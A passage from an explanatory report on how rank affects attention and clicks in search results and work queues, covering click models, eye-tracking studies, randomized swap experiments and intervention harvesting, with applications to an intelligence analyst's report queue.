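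Voting experiments have a similar problem. When researchers arrange search results to favour one candidate, undecided participants tend to move towards that candidate. But they also open more of the favourable pages, because those pages are at the top. Reading mostly one side could therefore change their minds even if they don't believe a page more because of its rank.

### The effect of the neighbours

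Reversing a page also changes what surrounds each result near the top, so Joachims and colleagues used reversed pages to test for quality-of-context bias, the effect that the quality of surrounding results has on clicks. They measured the quality of clicked results by the judges' ranking, in which 1 is the best. In the 2005 paper, which counted only clicks in the top five positions for this test, clicked results had an average judged rank of 2.67 on normal and swapped pages and 3.27 on reversed pages. Their 2007 analysis compared reversed pages with normal pages alone and found a smaller difference, with averages of 2.45 on reversed pages and 2.10 on normal ones. In both analyses, students clicked on somewhat worse results when the top of the page was worse.

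That finding is weaker evidence that neighbouring results affect people's judgment than its name suggests. A reversed page contains the same ten results as a normal one. If people mostly look at the top few results and those are poor, they will click poorer results even if they judge each one on its merits. To show that neighbours change the judgment, an experimenter would have to keep a result at the same rank and change the results around it.

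The Covid-19 experiments come close to testing how the quality of surrounding results affects clicks on a given result. Williams-Ceci and colleagues replaced one of the top three results with a false one for some participants, then compared how the accurate result just below it fared. Only 2.6 percent of those who saw a false result clicked it, and its presence changed neither the clicks nor the ratings of the accurate result below. But this was one bad result among nine good ones, and a page of mostly poor results might have a larger effect. According to Keane and colleagues, O'Brien and Keane found that people were more likely to choose a highly relevant result when it came before many irrelevant ones than when it came after other fairly relevant ones. Satisficing would also produce that pattern, because some people would have stopped at one of the earlier results.

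### How much such small samples can bear

The Cornell result that made trust bias famous comes from eleven students, six who saw Google's order and five who saw the top two results swapped. Together they viewed 199 pages of results. The statistical tests put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 3 in 1,000, but they treat each page as if it came from a different person. One student who always clicked the first result could have contributed a large part of the effect. Joachims and colleagues warn about a related assumption elsewhere in their article. Even if every page had come from a different person, 2 clicks out of 7 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent.

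Guan and Cutrell's experiment is more reliable in one respect. Every participant did tasks with the target at every rank, so a group of unusual people could not distort the comparison. But each percentage in their table is based on 18 people, and even fewer saw the target at the lower ranks. The steep fall between ranks 1 and 2 on informational tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between ranks 5 and 7 could be.

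Teams at Cornell, in Dublin, at Microsoft and in Hamburg each found that the same result gets fewer clicks when it is ranked lower, and the large online experiments show the same effect. The size of the effect is less certain. When the best result on the page was moved to the bottom, it kept a seventh of its usual first clicks in Dublin and more than half in Hamburg. The students, the tasks and the freedom to search again all differed, and with a few dozen people there is no way to tell which of these caused the gap.

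The settings were also narrow. Participants searched for facts and homepages, or picked one answer about Covid-19, on pages of ten plain links, without the AI answers that topped the pages in the study by Allawati and colleagues. None of the participants would have been accountable to anyone for leaving a good result unread at rank 8. A laboratory also can't collect enough clicks to estimate the examination probability for each rank precisely. That requires swapping results on a live system with many thousands of users.

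## Models of how rank turns into clicks

A click model is a formula for the probability that someone clicks an item in a list, given the item's rank, its relevance and sometimes the items around it. Engineers use click models to estimate relevance from logs and to predict how people will respond to a new ranking. Each model also implies an account of how people read a list. These accounts differ on how much the items at the top influence the attention lower items get, from not at all to entirely.

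In most of the models, relevance is a probability. If a page has a relevance of 0.8 for a query, 80 percent of the people who type that query would want it.

### A fixed share of attention for each rank

The position-based model is the simplest account that separates looking from choosing:

click probability at rank k = e(k) × r

Here e(k) is the probability that a reader examines rank k, and r is the item's relevance. If 30 percent of readers examine rank 4 and half of those find the item relevant, 15 percent of all readers will click it. The model assumes that readers click every relevant item they examine and nothing else, and that the chance of examination depends only on rank.

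Under these assumptions, correcting for position is easy. If 3 percent of readers click an item at a rank that 10 percent examine, its relevance is 0.03 divided by 0.1, or 0.3. But click data can only determine the ratios between examination probabilities, because doubling all of them and halving every item's relevance would predict the same clicks. Researchers therefore usually set the probability at rank 1 to 1 and estimate the others from items that have appeared at several ranks, ideally in experiments that swap items between ranks.

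The position-based model's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the results above an item. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, found an example in British searches for "myspace", a social network. When www.myspace.com was at rank 1, 97 percent of searchers clicked it. At rank 2, only 11 percent did, because the result above it was uk.myspace.com, the British version, and most people looked no further. On average, a result got about twice as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 2. A close relative of the position-based model, which applied the same average discount to every page, predicted that 21 percent would click www.myspace.com at rank 1.

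Engineers had noticed that clicks fall faster with rank when people are looking for a particular site, and some used a separate attention curve for those queries. Chapelle and Zhang argue that the drop is faster because the top result for such queries is usually excellent. This fits the laboratory evidence, in which people looked further down a page when its top results were poor. Attention decay measured on one set of lists may therefore not hold for lists with better or worse items at the top.

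In an analyst's queue, the position-based model would assign the report at rank 300 the same chance of being examined whether the night is quiet or there is an urgent threat at rank 2. That may be roughly right where analysts stop when their shift ends. But if following up the threat takes two analysts half the night, the team will get less far down the list.

### Leaving at the first good item

The cascade model puts satisficing into a formula. Readers click the first item that seems relevant and leave, so an item gets a click only if it is relevant and they have rejected everything above it:

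click probability at rank k = r(k) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(k−1))

If the first three items each have a relevance of 0.5, they will get clicks from 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of readers, respectively. If the first two had a relevance of only 0.1, the third would get clicks from 40.5 percent. The model needs no separate numbers for attention, because the decline in attention follows from the relevance of the items above.

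Craswell and Taylor tested how rank affects clicks in 2008 by altering the order of results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. They compared four hypotheses and a simple logistic regression. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. The data did not fit a model in which some people click rank 1 indiscriminately, or one in which attention simply fades with rank.

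Chapelle and Zhang also found that the cascade model predicted clicks better than the position-based model. They trained each model without the searches in which a page had appeared at rank 1, then used it to predict how often people clicked the page there. To test the cascade model, though, they had to discard every search that didn't have exactly one click, because under that model people never click twice and leave without clicking only after reading the whole list.

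Those restrictions matter more when people compare options. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes customer behavior on Thumbtack, a site where people hire plumbers, dog walkers and other professionals. Thumbtack records scrolling as well as contacts, and the data contradict the cascade model in several ways. Some visitors left without contacting anyone or reaching the end of the list, while others contacted several professionals. A minority scrolled back up by at least a few places. Even among people who had scrolled a long way, contacts fell steeply with rank, whereas the cascade model predicts that they would contact the last person they looked at.

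When customers contacted exactly two professionals from one list, they contacted the lower-ranked one first about 30 percent of the time. Chapelle and Zhang found clicks out of rank order in only about 3 percent of web searches, but the two figures aren't comparable because theirs includes the many searches with one click or none, which can't be out of order. Contacting a professional is also a bigger step than clicking a result, so a customer could read the list from top to bottom and then write to the fifth professional before the second. The backward scrolling is therefore stronger evidence against one-way reading than the order of the contacts.

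Thumbtack chose the position-based model, partly because it is simple and doesn't assume that people read in any particular order. That choice is a drawback if readers actually follow the cascade model. In a simulation, *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) found that a ranking system using position-based corrections learned much less from the clicks of readers who followed the cascade model than from the same number of clicks by readers who followed the position-based model.

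An analyst who has to clear a queue won't stop at the first good report, but one with a specific question, such as who owned a certain truck, might. That analyst could stop at an adequate report at rank 3 and never read a much better one at rank 9, and the office would have no sign that anything was missed.

### Reading on after a click

Two later models allow several clicks. The user browsing model keeps the form of the position-based model but makes examination depend on where the reader last clicked:

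click probability at rank k = e(k, j) × r, where j is the rank of the last click

For a page of ten results, this model uses 55 examination probabilities instead of ten, one for each combination of current rank and last click, including no click so far. Someone who has just clicked rank 6 may be more likely to examine rank 7 than someone whose last click was at rank 1. The idea is that a long run of unappealing items discourages people from continuing.

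The model attributes the whole effect of earlier clicks to attention. Wang and Pregibon (2010), in *User browsing models*, dispute that assumption for sponsored results. For instance, a click on one advert may indicate that the searcher is ready to buy, which would make the other adverts more relevant. Similarly, a report in a queue about a shipping company could make a later report about one of its captains worth reading.

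Chapelle and Zhang's own proposal, the dynamic Bayesian network model, distinguishes how attractive an item looks in the list from how satisfying it is once opened. Readers go down the list in order. After an item they don't click, they continue with a probability called perseverance, written γ. After a click, they continue only if the item failed to satisfy them:

chance of examining the next item after a click = γ × (1 − s)

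where s is the chance that the clicked item satisfies the reader. If γ is 0.9 and s is 0.6, 36 percent of those who click will read on. The cascade model is the special case in which both numbers are 1. Unlike the position-based approach, this model handled the "myspace" case well, predicting that 95 percent would click the address at rank 1.

Chapelle and Zhang fitted the model to 58 million British search sessions and got the best predictions with γ at 0.9. At that value, 39 percent of readers who click nothing would reach rank 10, and about one in 500 would reach rank 60. But a value of 1, at which all of them would read to the end, predicted clicks only slightly less well. Clicks on ten results are evidently a poor measure of how persistent people are, so it would be unwise to extend the estimate to a queue of hundreds.

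The two models imply different risks for someone reading a queue. In the dynamic Bayesian network model, an excellent report at rank 12 makes the reader less likely to examine rank 13. In the user browsing model, the bigger risk is a run of reports with nothing useful from rank 13 to rank 60, after which the reader may pay little attention to rank 61. The second risk seems more realistic for an analyst who must keep reading after finding a useful report.

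Separating attraction from satisfaction is also useful in a queue, where an analyst may open a report because of its subject line and find nothing useful in it. A system that counted openings as successes would then promote more reports with promising subject lines. Chapelle and Zhang found a related problem on the web. Their click-based estimates of relevance differed from paid assessors' judgments on 20 percent of page pairs, partly because people clicked on well-known brands when smaller sites were more relevant.

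### Trust as a second effect of rank

All these models assume that once a reader examines an item, its rank has no effect on the reader's judgment. Thumbtack's data cast some doubt on this. Even when customers had scrolled past the top ten professionals, contacts fell more sharply with rank than the company's estimate of quality did. Customers may have trusted the ranking, but they may also have scrolled past some of the lower entries without reading them.

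Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added trust to the position-based model by allowing for two kinds of mistake. A reader who examines rank k judges a relevant item to be relevant with probability p(k), and an irrelevant item to be relevant with probability q(k). Since the item is relevant with probability r, the chance of a favourable judgment is p(k) × r + q(k) × (1 − r). The reader must also have examined the item, so:

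click probability at rank k = e(k) × [p(k) × r + q(k) × (1 − r)]

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain r gives:

click probability at rank k = e(k) × q(k) + e(k) × [p(k) − q(k)] × r

At any rank, this is a linear function of relevance. The first term is the share of readers who would click a completely irrelevant item, and the multiplier of r is the slope. The position-based model is the special case in which readers make no mistakes, so p is 1, q is 0 and the line starts at zero.

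An invented example shows how a poor item can beat a good one.

| | Poor item at rank 1 | Good item at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Examination probability | 1 | 0.4 |
| Judged relevant if relevant | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judged relevant if not relevant | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Click probability | 1 × (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.59 | 0.4 × (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.31 |

Fifty-nine percent of readers click the poor item, and 40 of those 59 points come from people who wrongly judge it relevant. Thirty-one percent click the good item at rank 5, mainly because most readers never examine it. If everyone examined it there and judged it as before, 78 percent would click it.

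Dividing clicks by examination, the usual correction under the position-based model, gives relevance estimates of 0.59 for the poor item and 0.78 for the good one, which are in the right order but much too close together. An item with a relevance of 0.5 at rank 5 would get an estimate of 0.53, below the poor item. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) addresses this problem with a correction based on the straight line. Subtracting the first term and dividing by the slope recovers the true values. For the poor item, (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.2.

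Agarwal and colleagues fitted their model to millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive, where users saw about five or six results and could click only one. It predicted clicks better than the position-based model in all three data sets. Users seemed to recognize relevant items about equally well at every rank, but they were much more likely to click irrelevant ones near the top. In a live test on Gmail, with about 100 million queries for each version, a ranking trained with the trust correction got 0.33 percent more clicks than one trained with position-based corrections from swaps, a statistically significant but very small gain.

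The finding about relevant items is hard to reconcile with Guan and Cutrell's experiment, in which most people looked at the best result when it was at rank 4 but few clicked it. People searching their own email often know which message they want, so they may depend less on its rank. Clicks also can't determine examination and judgment separately, because the formula contains them only as the products e × p and e × q. At rank 5 in the example, an examination probability of 0.8 with judgment probabilities of 0.475 and 0.05 would produce the same clicks as the numbers in the table.

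Yet the two sets of numbers describe very different readers. In the table, 60 percent don't look at rank 5, while in the alternative only 20 percent don't look, but more than half of those who examine a relevant item there dismiss it. Swapping items doesn't reveal which set is right, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The clicks can support their conclusion that irrelevant items do relatively better near the top, but can't show that people rarely dismiss a relevant item they have examined.

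### Which model fits best

*A Comparative Study of Click Models for Web Search* (Grotov, Chuklin and colleagues, 2015) compared the main models on 32 million search sessions from Yandex, the Russian search engine. The table gives results from three of the tests. Fit to clicks is a log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better. The next column is the typical error when a model predicts how often people will click an item at rank 1 from its clicks at other ranks. The last column is the chance that a model scores a page that human assessors judged relevant above one they judged irrelevant. Guessing would give 0.5.

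| Model | Fit to clicks | Error at rank 1 | Agreement with assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | −0.267 | 0.354 | 0.581 |
| Cascade | minus infinity | 0.239 | 0.515 |
| User browsing | −0.249 | 0.343 | 0.581 |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | −0.259 | 0.286 | 0.517 |
| Item's click rate, ignoring rank | −0.300 | 0.261 | 0.535 |

No model did best on every test. The user browsing model fitted clicks best, while the cascade model failed completely on that measure because it gives a second click a probability of zero. But the cascade model was much better than the position-based model at predicting what happens when an item moves to the top, as Chapelle and Zhang had found, and even ignoring rank worked better than the position-based model there. None of the models was much better than guessing at identifying the pages that assessors considered relevant, although that test covered only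 112 queries.

No model has clearly proved best since, despite more data and faster software. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, fitted ten click models to the Yandex data and to more than a billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Many of the models performed almost equally well on the Yandex data. On the Baidu data, the models that predicted clicks best were not necessarily the best at ranking pages. A mixture of a position-based model and two models that ignore rank did better than any of the three alone at predicting clicks and at ranking. This may be because rank matters in some searches and hardly at all in others, but a mixture is also more flexible and could fit better for that reason alone.

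*From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro, 2026) is the most informative recent comparison. It used eye-tracking recordings of 87 people choosing films from a page like Netflix's, with ten rows of posters that they could swipe sideways. Versions of the position-based model mostly predicted the choices better than cascade models did, which is unsurprising because people looked through several rows and, after swiping, tended to start from the right.

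The team then checked the models against where people had looked. They fitted one position-based model from four different sets of starting values. All four fits predicted clicks equally well, with a score of −0.2304, but their scores for predicting clicks and gaze together ranged from −0.74 to −0.90. Another model with the same click score got −1.01 on the joint test, worse than a dummy model that gave each film a 2 percent chance of being looked at. A model can therefore predict clicks well and be badly wrong about what people examined, although the data set was small, with 2,387 clicks spread over 1,307 films, and a larger one would leave less room for such differences.

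Gaze data also allow a more direct test of whether rank matters after someone has looked at an item. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026), a thesis on the same kind of page, reports that clicks still depended on position among items that people had examined. People may glance at a poster without considering the film, so attention could still explain some of this effect. Queue software could record how long an analyst keeps each report open before dismissing it. That would be a cruder measure than gaze, but it would help distinguish unread reports from those that were read and rejected.

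## Measuring attention by rank with randomized swaps

Search companies can estimate how attention falls with rank without eye tracking, by showing the same items to different users at randomly chosen ranks and comparing how often people click them. The laboratory experiments had a few dozen participants, whereas a live search engine can collect tens of thousands of clicks in a few months.

Suppose a search engine swaps the results at ranks 1 and 4 for a random half of its users and keeps the usual order for the rest. The click rates in this table are invented.

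| | Shown at rank 1 | Shown at rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Item the engine ranks first | 30% | 12% |
| Item the engine ranks fourth | 15% | 6% |

When the item that the engine ranks first moves to rank 4, the share of users who click it falls from 30 percent to 12 percent, or 0.4 of its former level. The fourth item's clicks change in the same proportion when it trades places with the first. In the usual order, 30 percent of users click rank 1 and 6 percent click rank 4, a ratio of 0.2. This ratio underestimates how likely people are to examine rank 4 relative to rank 1 because it also includes a difference in quality between the items. At either rank, the fourth item gets half as many clicks as the first.

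### Why relevance cancels

Under the position-based model, where e(k) is examination at rank k and r is relevance, one item's clicks at two ranks compare as follows:

clicks at rank 4 ÷ clicks at rank 1 = [e(4) × r] ÷ [e(1) × r] = e(4) ÷ e(1)

Relevance cancels because an item keeps the same relevance when it moves, so nobody needs to measure it. A real system swaps thousands of different items, and their average relevance cancels. Because the swaps are random, with enough data the items that move are as relevant on average as those that stay. If engineers chose which items to move, for instance by demoting old pages, the two groups would differ in relevance and the calculation would fail.

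Randomized swaps measure attention relative to rank 1, not the share of readers who examine each rank. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) shows that relative attention is enough for training a ranking system, because multiplying every examination probability by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best. An office that wants to know how many reports go unread needs the actual share. If 70 percent of readers examine rank 1 and the ratio for rank 4 is 0.4, then 28 percent examine rank 4.

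### Shuffles, swaps and chains

The simplest experiment shuffles the whole list for a small share of users. Every item is then equally likely to appear at every rank, so average relevance is the same at each rank, and the click rates directly show how attention changes down the list. But these users get a ranking that ignores relevance. On a list of ten, the best item comes first only one time in ten. Demsyn-Jones rejected this method for Thumbtack because it would hurt customers and might damage the company's reputation.

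Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swapped only the top search result and the one at a randomly chosen rank, then compared how often people clicked the original top result at its new rank and at rank 1. They ran the experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, with ranks down to 21. Over those ranks, estimated attention fell to about 0.12 of its level at rank 1. That figure is probably too low, because they smoothed the noisy estimates by blending them with raw click rates, which exaggerate the decline in attention when better results are ranked higher. They also assumed that every rank below 21 got the same attention as rank 21, so their estimates provide no evidence about deeper ranks.

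Their simulations suggest that a ranking system can learn reasonably well when it overestimates attention at low ranks, but that underestimating it can do harm because the system then gives enormous weight to a few clicks near the bottom.

Swaps with rank 1 give the ratio that researchers want without any further steps, but they take the best item away from the top, sometimes by twenty places. Exchanging neighbours is much less noticeable. It gives the ratio between each rank and the next, and multiplying these ratios gives attention relative to rank 1:

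e(3) ÷ e(1) = [e(2) ÷ e(1)] × [e(3) ÷ e(2)]

If people are 60 percent as likely to examine rank 2 as rank 1, and 70 percent as likely to examine rank 3 as rank 2, they are 42 percent as likely to examine rank 3 as rank 1. Errors accumulate as more of these ratios are multiplied together. If each ratio has an independent error of 5 percent, the estimate for rank 11, which multiplies ten ratios, has an error of about 16 percent. Errors in the same direction accumulate much faster. If each ratio were just 1 percent too low, the estimate for rank 300 would be a twentieth of the true value.

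### Harvesting swaps from past rankings

Many systems have already shown the same items at different ranks for other reasons. Engineers often compare two ranking programs by randomly assigning each user to one of them (an A/B test), and the programs usually rank some items differently. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) treats these differences as swaps, a method called intervention harvesting. If one program puts an article at rank 2 and the other puts it at rank 5, the random choice of program also randomly chooses the article's rank.

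Some items are more likely to land at one rank than another. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (Fang, Agarwal and Joachims, 2019) gives the example of three programs that each handle a third of searches. If two of them put an article at rank 1 and the third puts it at rank 2, the article appears at rank 1 twice as often as at rank 2. The paper's method corrects for this by weighting each click in inverse proportion to the item's chance of getting that rank. Average relevance then cancels out, as it does in a deliberate swap. The method also fits one curve to all pairs of ranks, so that pairs with plenty of data compensate for pairs with little.

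Harvesting has no effect on users beyond that of the A/B test itself. It requires that the choice of program be unrelated to what people are searching for, which an A/B test guarantees. A company that replaced one program with another in September would have to assume that people searched for the same sorts of things before and after, which is doubtful for a site that students use.

The same search doesn't have to be repeated, because engineers can work out where each program would have ranked an item even if the user saw only one list. That would be useful in an analyst's queue, where a given report usually arrives once. An agency could randomly assign two scoring models to shifts and compare how often analysts escalated reports from the ranks each model gave them, without deliberately demoting any report.

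Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues tested the method on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, between May and August 2018. About 53,000 queries produced 25,600 clicks. Half of the queries were used for an experiment that swapped the paper at rank 1 with one as far down as rank 21, and the rest returned an unaltered list from one of three ranking programs. The harvested curve followed the swap curve closely, mostly within the swap curve's margin of error, and had a much narrower margin itself. The three programs were about equally accurate but agreed on the exact rank of only 7 percent of papers, so nearly every list supplied useful data.

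Google Drive, where people search their own files, was a harder case. Over two weeks, 877,689 queries went to one of two ranking programs, which produced the same top five in the same order three-quarters of the time. Only 244 results could have appeared at either rank 1 or rank 5, compared with 92,343 for ranks 4 and 5. The harvested curve still came close to the benchmark, which was estimated from a chain of swaps between adjacent ranks. A statistical method that estimates relevance and attention together, without random changes, was far from the benchmark, and raw click rates were the furthest from it. The benchmark came from a different period and a different ranking program, so the team had to assume that users' attention had stayed the same.

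In simulations with a known attention curve, the method that chains neighbouring ranks needed at least ten times as much harvested data as the method that combines all pairs to reach the same accuracy. Both methods became much less accurate when attention fell steeply, because so few clicks came from the bottom ranks. The same problem would limit any measurement of attention far down a long queue.

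### Thumbtack's program

Thumbtack ran enough ranking experiments to make harvesting possible, but Demsyn-Jones chose deliberate swaps because they left little room for error and were easy to explain to colleagues. Half of the site's traffic stayed outside the program. For each search in the other half, the system picked one of eleven pairs of ranks and swapped the results at those ranks if the list was long enough to contain both. Ten of the pairs were neighbours, from ranks 1 and 2 to ranks 10 and 11, and the other was ranks 11 and 19. Each pair received about 4.5 percent of all traffic.

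Thumbtack stopped comparing adjacent ranks after rank 11 because contacts further down were too rare to show a difference in a reasonable time. It used rank 19 instead of rank 20 for the last comparison because it expected the final place on the second page to get some extra attention, which would have hidden the decline in attention over the ranks above it.

Each estimate combines both items in a pair. In the invented table, the sum of the two click rates at rank 4 is divided by the sum of the two at rank 1: (12 + 6) ÷ (30 + 15) = 0.4. Each rate gets equal weight, regardless of how often people saw the item at that rank. A simple count of all contacts would consist mostly of lists in their usual order, because any given swap was rare. It would therefore bring back the difference in quality that the experiment was meant to remove.

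Visitors in the half of traffic with swaps were 0.47 percent less likely to contact at least one professional. If swaps did no harm, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time (p = 0.09), so the loss could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 1 percent. The company considered this loss tolerable.

The effect of position fell steeply over the first few ranks and then more gently. Rank 10, the last on the first page, did slightly better than rank 9, and the effect fell only slightly between ranks 11 and 19. Overall, position mattered much less than Thumbtack's earlier estimates from ordinary data had suggested. Thumbtack had mistaken part of the effect of the top professionals' better quality for an effect of their position, so it had been giving too much credit for contacts at low ranks.

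Two later ranking models used the new estimates. The first raised the share of visitors who made contact by 1.6 percent over the model it replaced, and the next raised it by another 0.7 percent, although that second gain might have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Both models included other changes, so only part of the improvement can be attributed to the swap program.

The flat stretch fits the Cornell eye-tracking data, in which students who scrolled paid roughly equal attention to ranks 6 to 10. People who open a second page have presumably decided to read it. But a single comparison covers the whole stretch, and the program provided no separate estimates for ranks 12 to 18. Rank 19 is also very near the top of a queue of 900 reports.

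### Looking and judging in one number

A swap measures the total effect of rank on clicks, which we can interpret as a difference in attention only if we assume the position-based model. If trust also varies with rank, as in the model of trust, we can't use clicks to separate its effect from that of attention. In the invented table, the swap would still give 0.4 if everyone examined both ranks but was two and a half times as likely to click an item at the top rank as at the lower one.

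Guan and Cutrell's small eye-tracking experiment shows how much the swap formula's estimate of attention can differ from where people look. Among people searching for a fact, equally many looked at the best result at rank 1 and at rank 2, but it got 16 clicks at rank 1 and 6 at rank 2. The formula would therefore put attention at rank 2 at 0.38 of its level at rank 1. Some of the looks may have been too brief to count as examination, but most of the drop in clicks had some other cause.

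Mistaken clicks don't bias the estimate if people are equally likely to make them at every rank. Trust makes them more likely near the top, so the ratio also depends on which items move. In the earlier model of trust, all of the hypothetical readers examine rank 1 and 40 percent examine rank 5, so the true ratio is 0.4. Moving an item with a relevance of 0.8 between those ranks would give a ratio of 0.36, while moving one with a relevance of 0.2 would give 0.18, because a less relevant item gains more from being trusted at the top.

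A partial check is therefore to compare the ratios for items the system scores high and items it scores low. If the ratios clearly differ, the position-based model is wrong. If they are the same, as in the invented table, trust could still be affecting clicks, provided it multiplies every item's clicks by the same amount at a given rank.

That last case is harmless for an engineer who only wants to correct clicks, since dividing by the ratio removes both effects together. More complex forms of trust do cause problems. Gong and colleagues simulated one that raised clicks by up to 60 percent at rank 1 and by less further down, with the amount also depending on the item. Methods that corrected only for exposure produced worse rankings than their own method, which also accounted for trust. Even in the harmless case, the ratio is a problem for an office that wants to know whether anyone read the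 report at rank 60, because it doesn't separate the two effects.

Swaps also change which results readers see before they reach a lower rank. Suppose people stop at the first relevant item, and the top result satisfies 80 percent of them while each of the next three satisfies 20 percent. In the usual order, only 13 percent of readers reach rank 4. If the results at ranks 1 and 4 are swapped, 51 percent do, because the best result no longer stops most of them at the top. The experiment would therefore estimate attention at rank 4 as 0.51, four times its normal value. Adjacent swaps disturb the list less, which was one of Thumbtack's reasons for using them, but in this example Thumbtack's calculation would still give 0.44. The error should be smaller on Thumbtack, where many people compare several professionals before they contact anyone.

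### Readers who adapt to the ranking

Most click models treat how a person reads a list as fixed. Demsyn-Jones argues that people choose how to read a list based on how good they expect the ranking to be, and revise that expectation as they read. A customer looking for a plumber who finds three poor matches at the top may stop relying on the order and read the first eight names with equal care. Full shuffling would then measure how people read a random list, but the company needs to know how they read a well-ranked one.

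Thumbtack did not test this argument, but the laboratory experiments with reversed pages support it, since students looked further down when the top results were poor. The argument is also a strong reason, besides cost, to prefer small swaps to full shuffling, because few customers will notice that the professionals at ranks 6 and 7 have changed places.

Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model. The model's reader knows that the ranking is informative but imperfect, spends a little effort to inspect each item, and does whatever gives the best result on average. The more informative the ranking is, the more reading concentrates at rank 1. Fewer people inspect the lower items, so the system collects less evidence that could reveal a good item ranked too low, even though no reader has made a mistake. Real people are less consistent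 than Ma's reader, but they plausibly rely more on a ranking that has served them well.

If so, an attention curve describes the readers of one ranking, and a company that improves its ranking should measure the curve again. This also makes the Google Drive benchmark less reliable, since it depends on the same curve applying to two ranking programs. Analysts who work from the same queue every day get far more practice judging its scores than someone who hires a plumber once a year, so they may adapt how they read the list more.

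### Different curves for different searches

A single curve also averages over people who want different things. Fang and colleagues collected 138,600 queries on arXiv from May to December 2018 and divided them into complex queries (those with operators such as AND or OR) and simple ones. Swaps between rank 1 and lower ranks gave clearly different curves for the two groups, and people who typed simple queries seem to have gone further down the list. The data probably include those from the earlier arXiv test, which began on the same day and used the same design, so this study adds detail about one site but doesn't independently confirm the method.

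Fang and colleagues suggest that complex queries are often lookups, in which people check the first few results and rephrase the query if none match, and that simple queries are more exploratory. Their click counts don't fit this explanation very well. Complex queries averaged more than one click each, while simple ones averaged less than half a click, and someone looking up a known paper would normally click once. Perhaps complex queries produced better results near the top, which gave people less reason to look further down.

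They then used a neural network to estimate a curve for each combination of circumstances, such as the length of the query, its subject category and the number of results. Every group of features improved predictions on new data, and subject category and query length helped most. The finding that attention varies with circumstances is more useful for other settings than the particular curves. In an intelligence office, the obvious circumstances to record would be how many reports are waiting, how long the shift has lasted, and whether the analyst has a specific question or has to clear the queue. Splitting the data by circumstance leaves less for each curve, though, and an office with six analysts has very little to begin with.

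### When clicks can separate relevance from attention

Researchers have recently worked out more exactly what data these methods need to make relevance and examination identifiable. The values are identifiable if only one set of them fits the clicks, apart from a common scale.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives engineers a way to test, before fitting a model, whether clicks can reveal relevance. In its simplest form, the test uses a graph with a dot for each rank and a line between two ranks if some item has appeared at both for the same query. Clicks can reveal relevance if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots. If items move within ranks 1 to 10 and within ranks 11 to 20 but never between the two groups, one could halve every examination probability in the lower group and double the relevance of every item there without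 changing the predicted clicks. In Thumbtack's program, the swap between ranks 10 and 11 prevents this by linking the second page to the first.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that similar items can sometimes take the place of identical ones. It studies two-tower models, which many companies use. In these models, one neural network, or tower, estimates relevance from an item's recorded features, and the other estimates the effect of rank. If two tips with almost the same features land at ranks 3 and 40, the pair can serve as one tip that has moved. This works only if items with similar features have similar relevance, and if features overlap enough across ranks to link them all. Recording more features about each item makes close matches rarer.

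In simulations of a million search sessions without any swaps, models that used features recovered the true attention curve. A model that gave every item its own relevance value recovered it only when some items changed places. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the models assumed. When Hager and colleagues dropped that condition, the estimated curves were wrong, and the errors were larger when the rankings were less random. In one test, the ranking program used all 136 recorded features of each page, while the click model had only 100.

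A queue could easily have the same problem if its scores depend on a source's track record but the log omits it. A click model will then attribute to rank some of the attention due to the source's reputation. Giving more weight to items in positions where they seldom appear reduced such errors in the simulations, but it could not help when the order never varied. Ma reports that Fris and Hager (2026) also found that flexible models may fail to separate relevance from examination without swaps or enough overlap in features.

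Even identifiable values can be uncertain when data are sparse. Most methods give a single estimate for each rank, with no measure of its uncertainty. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead estimate a range of plausible values, with a probability attached to each. In 100,000 simulated interactions with lists of five items, their best version produced ranges centred near the true values, while the standard model's single estimates were too low for the top three ranks. They regard the ranges as useful but approximate, because the training procedure could in theory shrink each range to a single point regardless of the real uncertainty. The method also assumes that the position-based model is correct, so the ranges can't show whether readers behave in some other way.

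Results on real data have been less encouraging than the simulations. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes 2024 work on search logs released by the Chinese company Baidu. In that work, learning methods designed to remove bias from clicks brought no improvement or only tiny ones. Ma describes the same result more specifically, reporting that standard corrections for examination did not consistently bring rankings closer to experts' judgments of relevance.

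Rank may still have a substantial influence on Baidu's users despite that result. A perfect correction for attention would reveal what users want to click, which could differ from what experts consider relevant, as it did for the well-known brands in Chapelle and Zhang's data. The corrections may also have used the wrong attention curve or the wrong account of how people read. Thumbtack judged its corrections by whether more customers found someone to hire, which avoids the disagreement between users and experts.

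Ma used the Baidu logs to learn relevance from how far down the list people went instead of from which items they clicked. The resulting rankings agreed more closely with the experts than those of comparable models trained on clicks. An intelligence office could use the same idea, because its software can record how far each analyst got in the queue even on a shift when nobody escalated anything.

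## Rank effects in shopping, feeds and recommendations

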